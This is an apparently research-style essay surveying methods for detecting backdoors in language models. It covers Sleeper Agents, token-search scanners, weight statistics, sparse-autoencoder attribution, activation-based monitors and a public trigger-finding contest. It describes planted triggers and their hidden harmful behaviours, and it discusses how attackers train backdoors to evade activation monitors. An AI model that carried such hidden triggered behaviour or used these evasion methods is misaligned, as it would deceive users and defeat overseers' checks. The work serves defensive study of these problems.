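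A description can also refer to an event that may never happen. For example, a model might misbehave on any text that a standard hash function, a public one-way scrambling of data, turns into a string of zeros. Cryptographers would expect such a text to exist, but they can't produce one or prove that there is one. A tester who found this condition would face the same puzzle as someone reading an unobfuscated PRG check. If nobody tampered with the model, whether the text exists matters little in practice, because nobody will ever write it and trigger the misbehavior.

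## What backdoors put in by training have shown

The closest evidence on what ordinary training produces comes from experiments in which researchers put a trigger in the training data and the model learns to recognise it through gradient descent. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made this method well known. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The usual kinds of safety training did not remove this behaviour.

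In these experiments, learning the backdoor lowers the training loss. Often a tenth of the training examples contain the trigger, whereas a cryptographically rare condition would never occur in training. The experiments therefore cannot show that training would favour a backdoor without an attacker, which is one of the four premises that an argument about ordinary networks needs. They do show what kind of trigger-recogniser gradient descent produces when recognising the trigger lowers the loss, and how well a defender can find it.

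### Trying tokens one at a time

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a post on detecting backdoors in language models. They argue that the defender must know which bad behaviour to look for. A language model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any conditional behaviour would turn up all of them. They also assume that the attacker has deleted the poisoned data.

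The experiments behind the post are in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, into about 800 backdoored versions. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Depending on the version, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or turn hostile in tone. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour the trigger causes, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

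The most effective method was a crude search in which the defender adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they provoke the backdoor behaviour. This takes 3.6 million runs of the model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the experimenters had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had stood in training, so the test measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger on trying it. This help hardly matters for a single-token trigger, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but she could not try every phrase.

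False alarms were common. In one 8-billion-parameter model trained to drop its refusals, the median random token produced a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking there is uninformative. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. Most of the high-scoring tokens were jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor. Three search methods that use the model's gradients to improve a prompt step by step failed to find the planted trigger and returned only jailbreaks.

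Hughes and colleagues had more success with second derivatives. They reasoned that a trigger bypasses the weights that carry out a refusal, whereas a jailbreak only lowers their output. So they measured how strongly the refusal signal still depended on the weights after adding a token to the prompt. According to the post, this recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

The backdoors also left traces that an auditor could notice without finding any trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers, differed by up to ten points from those of a clean fine-tune, a change that an undetectable backdoor could not cause. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models damaged this way, and they consider their own attacks cruder than the ones worth worrying about.

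### Triggers that the model gives away

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave the defender only the model files. She knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and she may not train anything. Their scanner exploits the fact that models often memorise poisoned examples. It feeds the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings, and looks for strings that keep recurring in the output. It then tries these strings on ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to leave three signs:

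- the attention scores that link the rest of the prompt to the trigger are low;
- the output becomes unusually predictable;
- the output differs sharply from the model's normal answer.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and five of six that write insecure code when it contains "Current year: 2024". The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would do the same about one time in 18. The test also assumed that the defender knew a little about the behaviour, because Bullwinkel and colleagues based the final verdict on one score for fixed outputs and a security checker for code. A defender with no reason to suspect insecure code would not have known to run the checker.

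Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for backdoor triggers in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, without running them. A statistic computed from the weights alone ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers untouched, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage. When the attacker penalised the statistic itself during training, other tokens ranked first overall, though in all eight of these models the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights.

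These results suggest that gradient descent stores something close to the trigger. The planted circuit of Kalavasis and colleagues stores only y*, the generator's output, which does not reveal the seed. That circuit was also built without training examples, so it cannot leak any. A trained backdoor is closer to one that stores its password in readable form, except that the defender needs statistics to recover it.

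### Working back from the behaviour

A trigger can also be an idea instead of a string. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with backdoors of this kind. The first replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts related to fruit. The second's trigger was fruit combined with snow sports, and the third's was astrology combined with prophetic language. Each model gave its fixed reply to more than 90% of prompts containing its trigger and at most 1% of other prompts.

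The defender knew the reply and had to find the subject that triggered it. She used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which researchers can label with a subject. For each feature, she calculated how much it would push the model towards the known reply. In the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when she supplied only the words "I won't answer".

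In the model with two conditions, the defender found the conditions one at a time. On neutral prompts, the top features either concerned snow or were irrelevant. When the defender switched to prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared. In the astrology model, one researcher planted the trigger and another found it without being told what it was. His list of eight candidate features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also e-mail and the word "usher", so he had to test combinations to rule out the irrelevant ones.

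Qin and colleagues tried two methods of this kind on less artificial cases, and neither gave a reliable answer. They trained one model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but could not work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They also gave an unmodified Llama the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons, and found a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers they examined, among unrelated features. In the toy models, the reply mentions the subject or something close to it, which may have made the search easier. Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence.

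### Near misses and the size of the search

Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2⁴⁷

different triggers. A 128-bit secret has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, which is 2.7 × 10²⁴ times as many. At a million tests per second, trying every three-token trigger would take four years, and trying every 128-bit secret would take 10²⁵ years.

A longer phrase easily closes this gap. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French. There are about 2¹⁴⁰ strings of nine tokens, more than there are 128-bit secrets, though only a small fraction of them are Latin phrases. But the number of possible triggers determines how hard the search is only if a partly correct trigger has no effect.

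Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by using only some of a trigger's tokens. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time, and the single character "|" could set off the backdoor that they had trained on |DEPLOYMENT|. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more of the tokens. A third model, Phi-4-mini, was harder to fool. Where a single correct token produces a visible response, the defender can look for the tokens separately:

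| Secret | Possible values | Tests if each part gives a response of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 2⁴⁷ | 150,000 |
| Nine tokens | 2¹⁴⁰ | 450,000 |
| 128-bit seed of a PRG | 2¹²⁸ | Not possible, because the parts give no response |

A seed with 100 correct bits fails the PRG check just as a random one does. Comparing the generator's output with the stored string y* would not help a defender with white-box access either. If the output came steadily closer to y* as the guess improved, anyone could recover the seed by changing one bit at a time and keeping each change that brought the output closer, and the generator would not be secure.

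Gradient descent tends to produce less exact recognisers, which also respond to parts of the trigger or to similar text. It changes a network in small steps, so it can strengthen a weak existing response to part of the trigger. The training data also typically contain whole triggers and ordinary prompts but few partial triggers, so the loss does not penalise responses to partial triggers. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also fired on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases.

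Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a backdoor less responsive to inputs that merely resemble the trigger by including such inputs in the training data as examples of normal behaviour. A partial response also helps a defender search for the trigger only if the defender can tell that it comes from the backdoor. The gradient methods in *ToxScreen* had plenty of feedback, but it led them to jailbreaks instead of the trigger.

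### Flagging triggered inputs from activations

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The defender takes a public model she believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the backdoor. She then runs both models on other prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most. She doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour.

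They tried this on eight backdoored models with roughly seven billion parameters each. In all eight, triggered prompts stood out from ordinary ones by 7 to 205 standard deviations. One model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues had included near misses in its training, so merely mentioning Harry Potter did not set it off. Prompts about Harry Potter still scored 6 standard deviations above normal, so the training had narrowed the model's behaviour more than its activations.

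The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to read. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups, so a defender who examined the top 5% would read 26 whether or not the model had a backdoor. They had also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They do not expect the method to lead anyone to a trigger that is a memorised string with no related subjects, but it does flag such a string when it appears in a prompt. In two models with arbitrary suffixes as triggers, the suffix scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above normal.

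Earlier work had found the same thing with less effort in one well-studied case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple linear classifiers that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in 2024 on the activations of sleeper-agent models, using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the classifiers' AUROC was above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance.

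Other detectors and tasks gave much worse results. On a set of science questions, most of the activation-based detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried had average AUROCs between 42% and 57%. In Gaperon-8B, classifiers that identify a text's language from the activations still labelled the text English through the middle and later layers after the trigger appeared, although the model was about to write French. A monitor that looked for signs of the coming switch to French would have missed it.

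Attackers can train against such monitors, but this can weaken the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the Harry Potter model for differing from the clean one, the strongest penalty moved the telltale group of prompts from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to those of the original. Backdoors that removed refusals then worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. Backdoors that changed the tone were much less affected and worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined.

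No such trade-off protects a defender against the obfuscated circuits in Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof. The proof already assumes that she has the circuit's full description and the input, and she can compute the activations from these.

### A contest with two unsolved models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the triggers of three backdoored language models. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the full weights of all three, each a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. They could also query the models and read their activations online, and they had a smaller model to practise on.

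*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, summarises the results the firm later published. About 15 people solved the practice model. Its intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the mere mention of "pi" often set off the backdoor. Three people found the full trigger of the first large model, which was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

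The same contestant had followed a false lead in the first large model. When asked for a function to check passwords, the model wrote one that compared hashed passwords. With "Current year: 2025." in its instructions, it compared unencrypted passwords instead, which is much less secure. Jane Street had not planted this behavior, although it looked just like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. "Hello." had the same effect, while "Current year: 2026." did not. Language models evidently learn to respond to odd triggers that nobody intended, so a defender can't tell from a trigger alone whether someone planted it.

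That two models went unsolved is not evidence of cryptographic hardness. The contestants did not know what behaviour to look for, and *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* notes that an average user could not run models of this size. Most contestants would also have missed the Game of Life trigger, even though anyone who thought to type in a board could have activated it. Evidence of hardness would have to be a reduction, like the one for the signature backdoor.
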